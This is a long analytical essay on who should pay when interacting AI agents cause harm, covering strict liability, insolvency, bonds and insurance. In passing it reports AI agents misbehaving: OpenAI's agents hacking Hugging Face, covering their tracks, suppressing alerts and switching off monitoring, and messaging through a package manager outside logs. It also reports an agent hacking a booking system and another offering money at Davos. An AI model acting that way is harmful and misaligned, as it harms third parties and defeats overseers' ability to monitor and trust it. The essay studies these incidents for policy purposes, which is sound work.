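Neither suit tests the liability proposal, because neither seeks damages for the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, and both depend heavily on what OpenAI knew, which would be irrelevant under strict liability. They also won't do much to clarify how to prove which agent caused a harm when the agents have different owners, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents carried out the attack.

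### Losses that nobody sues over

Some victims won't sue even if they could prove their case. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If a class costs $30, the person who lost her place won't hire a lawyer. If agents did this to a million people, the losses would be $30 million, but the deployers might face hardly any claims.

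A class action can combine small claims, but the victims must have enough in common, which is harder to show if a different combination of agents harmed each of them. The federal computer-crime law gives victims a private claim, but Dickinson Wright notes that it requires a loss of at least $5,000. A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, as California's has done. A deployer's risk of being sued then depends on what a public office chooses to investigate, so the proposal loses part of its advantage over regulation.

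Courts also refuse to compensate many losses that are large enough to sue over. A person who suffers only financial loss, without injury or damage to her property, usually can't recover it from a stranger who caused it by accident. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The US Supreme Court denied the charterer compensation because the ship wasn't its property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak had driven thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local businesses had lost their customers. The California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning and held that the businesses couldn't recover those losses in negligence.

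Many of the accidents people expect from interacting agents would cause this sort of loss. If two purchasing agents buy a supplier's entire stock and restaurants have to close for a weekend, existing law would usually give the restaurants no tort claim against the deployers. They would have to rely on their contracts with the supplier.

A strict liability statute could change this, but the judges' reasons for caution would remain. When a payment system fails, shops lose sales, their suppliers lose orders, and the suppliers' staff lose overtime, and it is hard to find a principled place to cut off liability. Private losses can also exceed the loss to society, because a shop's lost sales often go to its competitors. Making deployers pay for every financial loss would therefore often charge them for more harm than they had done, but exempting them from all of it would leave them too little reason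 to prevent a market-wide failure. A statute could cover a few kinds of financial loss that courts can measure fairly easily, such as the cost of restoring a system that an agent has broken.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, negligence law applies by default to harm from AI. The plaintiff must show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers who discussed these requirements on a panel in Washington in October expected particular difficulty when several parties had modified an open-source model.

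Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. The traditional test supports his view, because American courts deciding whether an activity is dangerous enough for strict liability often consider how common it is and how much the community values it. AI agents become more common every year, so the case for strict liability is probably getting harder to win, and imposing it on deployers would almost certainly require a statute. Calo still sees some use in negligence law, because it has already pushed companies towards better computer security.

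Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, because defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also argue that other people were at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

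AB 316's wording denies the defence to all three companies in the chain, X, Y and Z, because each used an AI system, although Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which one loses it. A more serious weakness is that Z can still argue that Y's agent caused the leak, and Y can still argue that X's did.

Congress had not passed any statute on liability for AI agents by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright reviewed the law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. It would make a developer liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if the developer knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The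 bill is therefore based on fault and would not help the neighbour in the chlorine example.

The AI LEAD Act would create federal product liability for AI, but PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill only as introduced. On 7 October, a House Democrat published a draft law that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The European Union has done more to make proof easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, still requires an injured person to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But if she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets.

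If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

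If the leak happened in Europe and the neighbour could show that Y's agent was defective, the directive would not let the agent's manufacturer reduce its liability because Z also contributed to the damage. The directive also makes manufacturers jointly liable if more than one is responsible. But if each agent was reasonably safe and only the combination was dangerous, she may be unable to show that any product was defective.

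In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law that would have helped with claims against deployers, which the directive mostly leaves out. Under this proposal, the AI Liability Directive, courts would have presumed in certain circumstances that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Liability would still have required fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Claims against deployers in Europe still depend mainly on each country's own rules.

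### Contracts that move the bill

Companies can also use contracts to shift liability. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers, which it doesn't name, has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The neighbour never agreed to those terms, so she keeps any claim she has against the provider. The EU directive also forbids manufacturers to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. But if Y pays the neighbour and the fault was in the provider's model, Y may be unable to recover the money from the provider.

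Contract terms that leave customers with more of the risk would make no difference if customers could judge that risk and negotiate a lower price for the model, but a small haulier can probably do neither. Such terms therefore weaken the case for making only deployers liable, since that rule relies on deployers to push developers towards safer models. The AI LEAD Act would restrict unconscionable (grossly unfair) waivers of liability.

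In a chain of agents, it might be that no human sees the terms. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract without a human reviewing it, as Dickinson Wright notes. When Y's agent booked the warehouse space, it may have accepted a clause that made Y responsible for anything that happened there.

### What logs and agent identities could prove

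Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every hand-over between agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received, and what it produced. Each agent would also have a verifiable identity linking it to its developer. For the liability proposal, the identity would have to name the deployer as well, since thousands of companies may use the same developer's model.

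With such records, the neighbour's lawyer could trace the drums from Z to Y to X. The records would show that X's agent gave a brand name, Y's agent passed on only a size and a weight, and Z's agent never asked what was inside. That would be good evidence that all three contributed, and under joint liability for indivisible harm the neighbour would not need to prove their shares. Logs can also show where an agent exceeded its instructions, which is why *Acting with AI* treats them as the main evidence. In the Davos case, a log could show when the agent stopped asking for meetings and started offering money.

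Some of the technology exists. Srinivasan mentions protocols from Anthropic and Google that let agents communicate across companies, and published conventions from the OpenTelemetry project for recording what agents do. She argues that a legal duty to use such tools is missing. In the US Senate, the proposed AI AGENT Act (a different bill from the Hawley–Murphy one) would have the national standards institute, NIST, find or develop ways to verify agents' identities and actions. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, lists liability for agents' mistakes among the questions the bill leaves open.

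Even a complete log records only what happened. To learn whether Z's agent would have separated the drums if it had known about the chlorine, engineers would have to re-run it many times with the missing information added. They could do this only if the developer had kept the exact version of the model, and they would learn only how often the agent separated the drums in those runs. The log also would not show how to divide the damages among the companies, because X, Y and Z each left something out and deciding whose omission was worst is a matter of judgement.

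Logs may also be incomplete or false. The companies that keep them may be the ones that would have to pay, and California accuses OpenAI in its complaint of giving investigators little beyond public information and redacted messages. Agents themselves may interfere with the evidence. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the Hugging Face attack, according to The Pulse of NH. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the attorney general's statement that OpenAI itself found agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. According to one panellist in Keith's report, the agents had been using a software package manager as a message board before the attack. A log of official hand-overs would have missed those messages.

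A law could presume that a deployer contributed to the harm if it should have a log and can't produce one, which would give deployers a reason to keep good records. The EU directive treats manufacturers that withhold evidence in a similar way. Victims would still need some evidence that the deployer's agent was present, which an identity system could supply. The presumption would not help against a deployer whose agents had kept messages out of an apparently complete log.

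Hand-over logs are least useful when agents affect each other without exchanging messages. Two pricing agents may react only to each other's prices, and agents from 300 deployers can overload a hospital's system without contacting each other. In such cases, the best evidence comes from the platform, as it did after the Flash Crash. Even with the futures market's audit trail, Kirilenko and colleagues had to judge whether the high-frequency traders had caused the crash or only made it worse.

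## What happens when those liable cannot pay?

A firm with $60,000 can pay at most $60,000 in damages, whatever a court awards. If its agents do $100,000 of harm, the victims go without the other $40,000. The firm knows this beforehand, so it has less reason to prevent the harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, and therefore takes too little care and engages in too much of the risky activity.

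### Care when assets are limited

In the 1983 model, a firm has assets y, and if it causes harm h, there is a probability q that someone sues it. It chooses the spending on care, x, that minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. If the firm can pay in full and victims always sue, this is the same as society's cost, x + p(x)h.

In Shavell's numerical example, where p(x) = e^(−0.1x), the firm spends 10 ln(q·min(h, y)/10) dollars on care. The table applies this to firms with $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of a lawsuit. The last column shows the result if a regulator instead requires every firm to spend $86.12.

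| Harm from an accident | First-best care | Care under liability | Care plus expected harm, first-best | Care plus expected harm, under liability | Care plus expected harm, under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $69.08 | $62.15 | $79.08 | $82.15 | $87.94 |
| $30,000 | $80.06 | $73.13 | $90.06 | $93.13 | $91.58 |
| $60,000 | $87.00 | $80.06 | $97.00 | $100.06 | $97.03 |
| $100,000 | $92.10 | $80.06 | $102.10 | $113.40 | $104.31 |

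The 50% chance of escaping a lawsuit lowers care by about $7 in every row. Once the harm exceeds $60,000, care stops rising, because the firm has nothing more to lose. The most dangerous firms therefore cause $33 of expected harm each instead of $10.

Shavell reports that liability is better than the uniform standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance, but worse when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. His formulas give average costs per firm of $94.73, $96.17 and $99.44 under liability, compared with $96.12 under the standard. The second case is therefore effectively a tie, with the standard ahead by about five cents.

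In this example, liability is weakened more by victims not suing than by firms being unable to pay. The average cost would be $94.87 if firms had only $60,000 but victims always sued, and liability would easily be the better option. It would rise to $97.68 if firms could pay in full but victims sued only half the time, which would make liability the worse option. Courts could in principle correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages. Shavell shows that if an injurer pays in only half of the cases, doubling damages restores the right incentive. But a firm with $60,000 can pay double damages only for harm of up to $30,000, so the correction fails for the most dangerous firms.

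Limited assets matter far more when the possible harm is many times what the firm owns. A firm that has $10,000 and could do $100,000 of harm spends $69.08 on care, even if victims always sue. Its expected harm is then $100, instead of the $10 it would be if the firm could pay for all the harm.

This problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose victims always sue and a firm could do $100,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the firm takes first-best care only if it has at least $100,000 in assets. Under negligence, it can avoid all damages by spending $92.10 on care, which is worthwhile if it has more than about $36,800. This is a drawback of holding small deployers strictly liable, although negligence works this well only if the court knows what care was reasonable.

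Neither rule stops a firm with few assets from doing too much of a risky activity. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) describes a person with $100,000 whose activity has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but he expects to pay only $1,000 because he can lose no more than he has. If the activity is worth $4,000 to him, he goes ahead, and society loses $6,000 on average.

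### Evidence from hazardous industries

Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose, by handing dangerous work to a firm that owns little. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for diseases that workers develop years after exposure to a hazard. The delay helps the company because the small firm may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Liability became stricter between 1967 and 1980, and their regression across the US economy linked this change to faster entry of small firms in risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that firms facing such claims were also less likely to keep all stages of production in-house.

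These patterns don't prove that companies were evading liability. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, showed that stricter liability can attract new firms even if every firm can pay in full. If harm rises steeply with a firm's output, higher damages make large firms more expensive to run, so each firm produces less and the market has room for more of them. In his model this entry is efficient, unlike entry to evade liability, but we can't tell the two apart by counting new firms.

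Evidence from pollution is more favourable to strict liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) examined how accidental releases from 1987 to 1995 varied with US state laws that make polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous waste. These laws differed between states and changed over time. Releases were rarer and less severe under strict liability, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution affects which states adopt it. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability by their lack of assets, may have specialised in riskier processes, but the study did not find that the number of small firms had necessarily grown.

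The clearest test of a remedy comes from Texas, which began requiring oil and gas operators to post bonds in the early 2000s. A bond is money, or a financial company's promise of money, that the state can claim if the operator leaves damage behind. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared operators' behaviour before and after the requirement applied to them. An earlier version of the study reported that about 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small firms, often with poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80% of the firms that stayed, oil production fell by about 4%. Environmental damage by small firms fell substantially, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

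Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction, the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after its subsidiary. Some regional courts had held parents liable more readily, so the ruling gave new protection only to parents in those regions. Akey and Appel compared plants owned by those parents' subsidiaries with other plants and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The plants had cut back on pollution control rather than increased production.

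In both settings, firms took less care when somebody else would bear part of the loss. An effect of 5% to 9% is worth preventing, but it is small enough to suggest that limited liability doesn't make most companies reckless. These firms had other reasons to control pollution, including regulation, and deployers of AI agents may have fewer.

### Which AI companies could pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concluded that, among AI developers, the largest technology companies could absorb a liability of $20 billion but start-ups probably could not. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research.

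Anthropic and OpenAI have grown since then, but whether either could pay $20 billion would depend on how much cash it had left after the disaster and how much it could still borrow or raise from investors. A high valuation does not show that it could pay, because valuations are based on the profits investors expect, and a disaster large enough to produce such a claim would lower those expectations just when the company needed the money. The company's models, which are among its main assets, might also lose much of their value if they had caused the disaster.

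The big developers can afford to pay for ordinary accidents. The $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI is 0.5% of $20 billion. Limited assets would have little effect on a developer's precautions against accidents of that size.

The problem is much more serious with deployers, whom the proposal would make liable first. In most industries, a firm needs expensive equipment to do great damage, so dangerous firms usually have some assets. For example, a haulier that could wreck a bridge has a lorry. But someone with a few hundred dollars can rent an agent that runs on the same model as a bank's agent. If that agent sends damaging commands to a factory, the loss depends on the factory's value, not on the deployer's savings.

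Larger deployers could create the same problem by running their agents through a shell company that owns almost nothing. Forming one takes little capital. Shavell noted in 1986 that US states typically set no minimum, and that Kentucky had abolished its $1,000 requirement. Suppose a retailer runs 500 agents through a company with $10,000 in assets, each agent could do $100,000 of harm, and accidents are rare enough not to coincide. On Shavell's figures, the retailer's spending on care and damages falls from $102.10 to $79.08 per agent. Across all 500 agents, it saves about $11,500, while expected harm rises from $5,000 to $50,000.

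Courts sometimes make the owners of such a company pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The victim must first find the owner, then persuade a court that the company went beyond the ordinary use of limited liability. The company may have closed by then. Harm from AI agents usually appears sooner than cancer from a workplace chemical, so owners have less time to disappear, but the time needed to trace the harm to the right agent could give them more.

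Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, leave victims with even fewer people to sue. A developer that rents out its model over the internet can watch for misuse and close a deployer's account, but it can do neither when deployers run their own copies of a published model, and it may not know that they exist. If an agent that a student runs at home damages a company's records, the student may be the only person the company can find who had any control over it.

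### When one of several liable parties is insolvent

If multiple parties are liable and one can't pay, the liability rule determines whether the victim or the remaining parties bear its share. In the chlorine leak, suppose the neighbour's damages are $90,000, the three companies owe a third each, and the warehouse company Z has no money. The neighbour receives $60,000 under several liability and the full $90,000 under joint and several liability, with X and Y ending up paying $45,000 each in the second case.

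California's mixed rule would give her an amount in between. If the companies were at fault, and her loss were $60,000 in medical bills and $30,000 in pain and suffering, she would recover all $60,000 for the bills but only $20,000 for pain and suffering.

The choice also affects care. Return to two deployers whose agents have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of 1,000, where each could halve that original risk with a limiter costing 30. If both can pay, neither fits one, under either rule. Now suppose one of them owns only 100. It expects to pay 10, so a limiter would save it 5 and it won't buy one. The richer deployer's choice depends on the rule:

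- Under several liability, it owes 500 after an accident, or 50 on average. A limiter saves it 25, so it does nothing, and the total cost stays at 100.
- Under joint and several liability, it owes the 900 that the other can't pay, or 90 on average. A limiter saves it 45, so it fits one, and the total cost falls to 80.

Insolvency has thus improved the outcome under joint liability, because it has put nearly all of the loss on a party that can respond. Joint liability also helps when it takes two limiters to prevent the harm. The richer deployer would gain by paying for both, since they cost 60 and save it 90. Under several liability they would save it only 50, so it wouldn't offer to pay for both.

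If a solvent deployer can't get another deployer to accept a limiter, it can refuse to deal with that deployer's agent. Joint liability therefore gives solvent firms a reason to check who is behind the agents they deal with, which a regulator might find hard to do. Joint liability would also shut out small deployers that can't prove they are safe or able to pay, including some that are safe.

The argument fails when the parties have no dealings with one another. When 300 deployers' agents overloaded the hospital's appointment system, each deployer's share of the damages was $1,000. If 299 had no money and the law held them all jointly liable, the last would have to pay the full $300,000 for a failure it could not have prevented. It could best protect itself by no longer sending requests, or by moving its assets out of claimants' reach before an accident. Joint liability could then drive solvent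 firms out of the market and leave only deployers with no assets to lose.

### Minimum assets and bonds

A government can restrict an activity to those with enough assets. This excludes the people who have the least reason to be careful, but also people whose activity is worth its risk. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. An owner willing to pay that $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would stop him if he had less.

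Shavell's 2005 model assumes that people's gains from an activity are unrelated to their wealth. Under that assumption, a minimum asset requirement helps only if the average gain is smaller than p(0)h, the expected harm when nobody takes any care. A minimum would probably not help for an agent that compares hotel prices, because most users gain more from it than others could lose, even if the users are careless. It might help for an agent that can move money or chemicals.

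Even then, the best minimum asset requirement is lower than the possible harm. People who own almost enough to pay for the harm make nearly the right choices, so society loses almost nothing by letting them take part, and it gains from those whose activity is worth the risk. This is a theoretical reason not to require deployers to own enough to pay for their worst accident.

The result changes if care reduces the size of the harm rather than its probability. Kim and Koh reworked Shavell's model for this case in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* and found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity altogether could be best. For example, if the retailer's spending cap cut the damage from $5 million to $1 million, a deployer with $100,000 would gain nothing from it, because it would lose everything either way. Many of the precautions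 that work against unforeseen interactions, such as shut-offs and spending limits, also reduce the size of the harm.

A minimum-asset rule is also easy to evade, because a firm can show that it has the money and then spend it or pay it to its owners. A bond prevents this by setting the money aside. A deployer can deposit $50,000 and lose the use of it for as long as its agents run, or it can pay a bonding company a yearly fee to guarantee the sum. The bonding company will want to know how likely the deployer is to cause a claim and whether it could pay the company back, so a small firm with a good record may enter the market without having $50,000, but a firm without a record may find no guarantor.

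The Texas figures give some idea of how many AI deployers a bond might drive out. Losing 6% of them would be worthwhile if they were mainly the careless ones. Oil regulators could tell which firms had been careless from years of records on wells and spills, but most AI deployers have no such record, so a bond might also remove many harmless newcomers. A marketplace could reduce this loss by setting bonds according to what an agent may do there, with none for an agent that only reads prices. It could also refuse entry to any agent without the required bond, which would reach people who run open-weight models at home, where no inspector would find them.

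### Parents, lenders and compulsory insurance

Making a parent company vicariously liable for its subsidiary removes much of the advantage of a shell, because the parent can usually insist that the subsidiary's agents are safe. This liability may also deter parents from setting up subsidiaries. Little is lost when the subsidiary would have existed only to avoid damages, but more is lost when it would have been a risky new business that the parent would have financed up to a limit, though not at the risk of everything else it owns.

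Lenders have less control, and holding them liable can make borrowers less careful. Shavell describes work by Rohan Pitchford on lenders that can't see how careful a borrower is. A liable lender charges more for the loan, so the borrower has less to lose in an accident and less reason to prevent one. For instance, a deployer with $200,000 that must pay an extra $30,000 in interest has only $170,000 at stake. But lenders may also insist that owners put more of their own money into the firm, which gives them more reason to take care. Pitchford concluded that lenders should usually bear only part of the liability, and Marcel Boyer and Jean-Jacques Laffont reached similar conclusions.

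If lenders were liable, the higher interest they charged would keep some deployers out of the market, and deployers without a track record might get no loan. Lenders may also protect themselves by holding less capital, as James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman warned about parties liable for harm that others cause. A cloud company that can monitor and stop an AI agent is a better candidate for such liability than a bank that only lent money to the agent's owner.

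Compulsory insurance usually excludes fewer people than a minimum-asset rule because a deployer needs only enough money for the premium. In an example adapted from Shavell, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. It is worth $5,000 to two thirds of people and $15,000 to the rest, so only those who would gain $15,000 should take part. Without any rule, people with less than $50,000 expect to pay less than $5,000 in damages, so they all take part. Requiring at least $50,000 in assets prevents this, but it also excludes poorer people who would gain $15,000. If everyone must instead have insurance or assets to cover the full $100,000, those who would gain only $5,000 stay out because a full policy costs $10,000. Anyone with at least $10,000 who would gain $15,000 can take part.

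People with less than $10,000 still can't enter, however much they would gain. This matters more for individuals than for companies because, as Shavell points out, a firm may be able to borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium, whereas a person who uses an agent for convenience has no such profits. A law could therefore require full cover from businesses and less from individuals, but victims would then bear the rest of the loss unless a public fund paid it. US states such as New Jersey and New York have used such funds for victims of uninsured drivers.

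Few deployers who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause would voluntarily buy full cover. For someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm, seven tenths of the premium would go toward damages he couldn't pay himself. Compulsory insurance makes him pay for the whole risk, so he runs his agents only if they are worth that cost. But it could also make him less careful than he would be without insurance, if the insurer can't observe what he does.

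## Can compulsory insurance do the regulator's work?

Compulsory insurance provides money to pay for harm a deployer is liable for, but it also moves the loss to the insurer. The deployer then has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. The liability proposal depends on insurers more than offsetting this effect. If strict liability affects most deployers only through their premiums, insurers have to find out which deployments are dangerous and either charge more for them or insist on changes, much as a regulator would.

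### How an insurer could reduce harm

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways liability insurers influence their customers: risk-based pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to cover), contract design, claims management, loss-prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators.

An insurer could use most of these on the retailer with 500 purchasing agents. It could charge less if the retailer caps what each agent may order, and set a deductible, so that the retailer pays the first $50,000 of any claim. It could also send an engineer to inspect the agents' permissions and logs, and cover only agents with a working shut-off. If the retailer won't cooperate, the insurer can refuse to cover it, and where insurance is compulsory the retailer then can't run the agents. Insurers also refuse claims from customers who lied on their applications.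 A compulsory scheme would probably have to make the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money from the retailer afterwards, because otherwise the retailer's lie could leave the victim unpaid.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers could do some of the regulator's work better than the government. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, compares premiums to a tax equal to the harm an activity is likely to do. An insurer only has to set the premium discount for installing a limiter, and each deployer can then work out whether the limiter is worth buying, whereas a regulator has to decide whether everybody must install one. Unlike an agency, an insurer also loses money if it misjudges the risk.

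Insurers pay for research too. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars, and home insurers are paying for a laboratory that simulates hurricanes. An insurer of AI agents could fund studies that no deployer would buy alone. In the earlier example, a $50 study was worth $5.50 to each of 20 deployers. An insurer that covered ten of them could pay for the study out of the $55 that the study would save them.

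### When an insurer outweighs moral hazard

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout, who works for an AI insurer, weighs the carelessness that insurance causes against the harm that insurers prevent. He calls the result a net regulatory effect if insurance reduces harm overall, and a net hazard effect if it increases harm.

Shavell illustrates what this depends on with a firm that has $10,000 in assets and whose accident would do $100,000 of harm. Suppose that victims always sue and that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

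| Arrangement | Care | Expected harm | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $69 | $100 | none |
| Full cover, and the premium reflects the firm's care exactly | $92 | $10 | $10 |
| $1,000 deductible, and the insurer can't observe care | $46 | $1,000 | $990 |
| $10,000 deductible, and the insurer can't observe care | $69 | $100 | $90 |
| $1,000 deductible, and the insurer requires and checks $80 of care | $80 | $34 | $33 |

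Insurance makes this firm safer if the insurer can enforce more than $69 of care, but may make it more dangerous if the insurer can enforce less. If the firm owned $100,000, it would spend $92 on care without insurance, and an insurer could at best match that. Trout argues more generally that insurers can improve on liability only where something already distorts firms' decisions. The standard example is a lack of assets. For AI developers, he adds the race for market share, safety research that also benefits competitors, and overconfident founders.

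Even an insurer that can't observe how careful a firm is makes the firm pay for the whole risk. With the $10,000 deductible, running the agent costs the firm $169 instead of $79, so the firm will stop running it if the agent is worth less than $169.

How hard an insurer tries to prevent losses depends partly on the size of the policy, since inspecting a small customer can cost nearly as much as inspecting a large one. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. He also reports wide agreement that mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, prevent losses better than investor-owned insurers.

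Under negligence, an insurer can save money by making its customer look careful, for instance by keeping damaging records out of court. Strict liability reduces the gain from this because the customer is liable however careful it was, so improving safety is more often the cheaper way to reduce claims.

### What insurers have achieved elsewhere

Workers' compensation is the closest existing arrangement to the proposal. In the United States, employers generally have to insure against injuries at work and pay for them without proof of fault. Insurers have long adjusted each employer's premium to its claims record, a practice called experience rating. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence that this made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms.

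Size would matter because an insurer learns little about a small firm from even a decade without claims. Suppose a careful small deployer has a 1% chance of a claim each year and a careless one has a 4% chance. The chance of going ten years without a claim is then about 90% for the careful deployer and 66% for the careless one. No deployer has been running AI agents for that long.

Other evidence from Trout's survey is mixed. One US study of car insurance found that drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were already safer than average and then became 30% safer. Another found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Insurance against small, frequent pollution releases sometimes made firms behave worse and at best helped a little, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the harm. Insurers that cover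 employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits and did less to reduce discrimination itself.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are the best-known sceptics. According to Trout, they say that deductibles should count as an absence of insurance, not as a way for insurance to make firms safer. The table supports this, since the $10,000 deductible only restores the care the firm would have taken with no policy. They also point out that competition discourages insurers from teaching customers safety, because a rival can then offer the safer customer a lower premium.

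Evidence that insurance reduces harm therefore has to compare outcomes with and without it. A discount for sprinklers shows that an insurer cares about fires, but not that insurance leads to fewer of them. The pollution results come closer to that comparison, and they support insurance mainly where a single accident could be very expensive.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is a harder test because the risk is technical and keeps changing. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to expand the market. Officials expected insurers to use past claims to learn which safeguards worked, reward customers for using them, and update their requirements every year.

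Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) reports that the cyber insurance market grew, but insurers did very little of a regulator's work. They rely mainly on long questionnaires to assess a company's security. A company that encrypts its data badly can truthfully give the same answer as one that encrypts it well. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may not get a lower premium.

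The insurers didn't learn much from their own claims either. In another article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after a breach. These lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the record.

Insurers were much better at staying solvent. Trout reports that the industry's loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums, was only 32% in 2017, even though the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses that year. The ratio rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, then fell after insurers raised their prices. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff describe an unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, after which many customers' premiums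 doubled or tripled. If the wave began in 2019, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

Insurers also protected themselves by excluding or limiting the worst cases. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shut down computers around the world. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, puts the damage at about $10 billion. Trout estimates insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion. If both estimates are roughly right, insurers paid for between 4% and 15% of the damage.

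These accounts are compatible. As Trout says, an insurer can set the right price for a whole market without knowing which of its customers are careful. A solvent insurer can compensate victims, but deployers will take more care only if the insurer can distinguish a safe deployment from a dangerous one.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, may be an exception. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making it standard in the 2010s. Insurers often demanded it, though Schwarcz and Wolff note that companies sometimes forget to switch it on for old accounts. Cyberattacks must also have persuaded many companies to adopt it.

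Insurance may even have encouraged some attacks. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that the ransoms insurers pay fund more hacking, which increases insurance sales.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to turn out like cyber insurance, except where accidents are frequent and hard to hide, as with self-driving cars. They are much less hopeful about agents that place unwanted orders or send money to the wrong account. Schwarcz also wrote the other critique, with Abraham, so the two are not independent, and Trout has a professional interest on the other side. But the cyber record supports the critics on the point that matters most to the proposal, because after twenty years of claims most insurers still don't base premiums on each customer's precautions.

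### One insurer for many agents

An insurer that covers several interacting deployers can gain from precautions that no single deployer would buy. In the earlier example, two deployers share damages equally, so neither buys a limiter that costs 30 and would prevent 50 of harm. If they have different insurers, neither insurer has a reason to insist on a limiter, because it would save only 25. But an insurer that covers both would save 50 per limiter. It could take 40 off the premium of any deployer that fits one, leaving both deployers and the insurer better off.

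Holmström's result implies that courts can't achieve this by dividing the damages. The insurer can, because it pays for all the harm and can check whether the limiters are in place. But in a market with hundreds of deployers, an insurer would benefit from a precaution roughly in proportion to the share of liable deployers it covers.

LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police recover stolen cars, also protects other people's cars because thieves can't tell which cars have one. Owners ignore that benefit to others, but Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers often give a 20% discount for fitting the device. Trout also cites a study of housing insurance in Switzerland as evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

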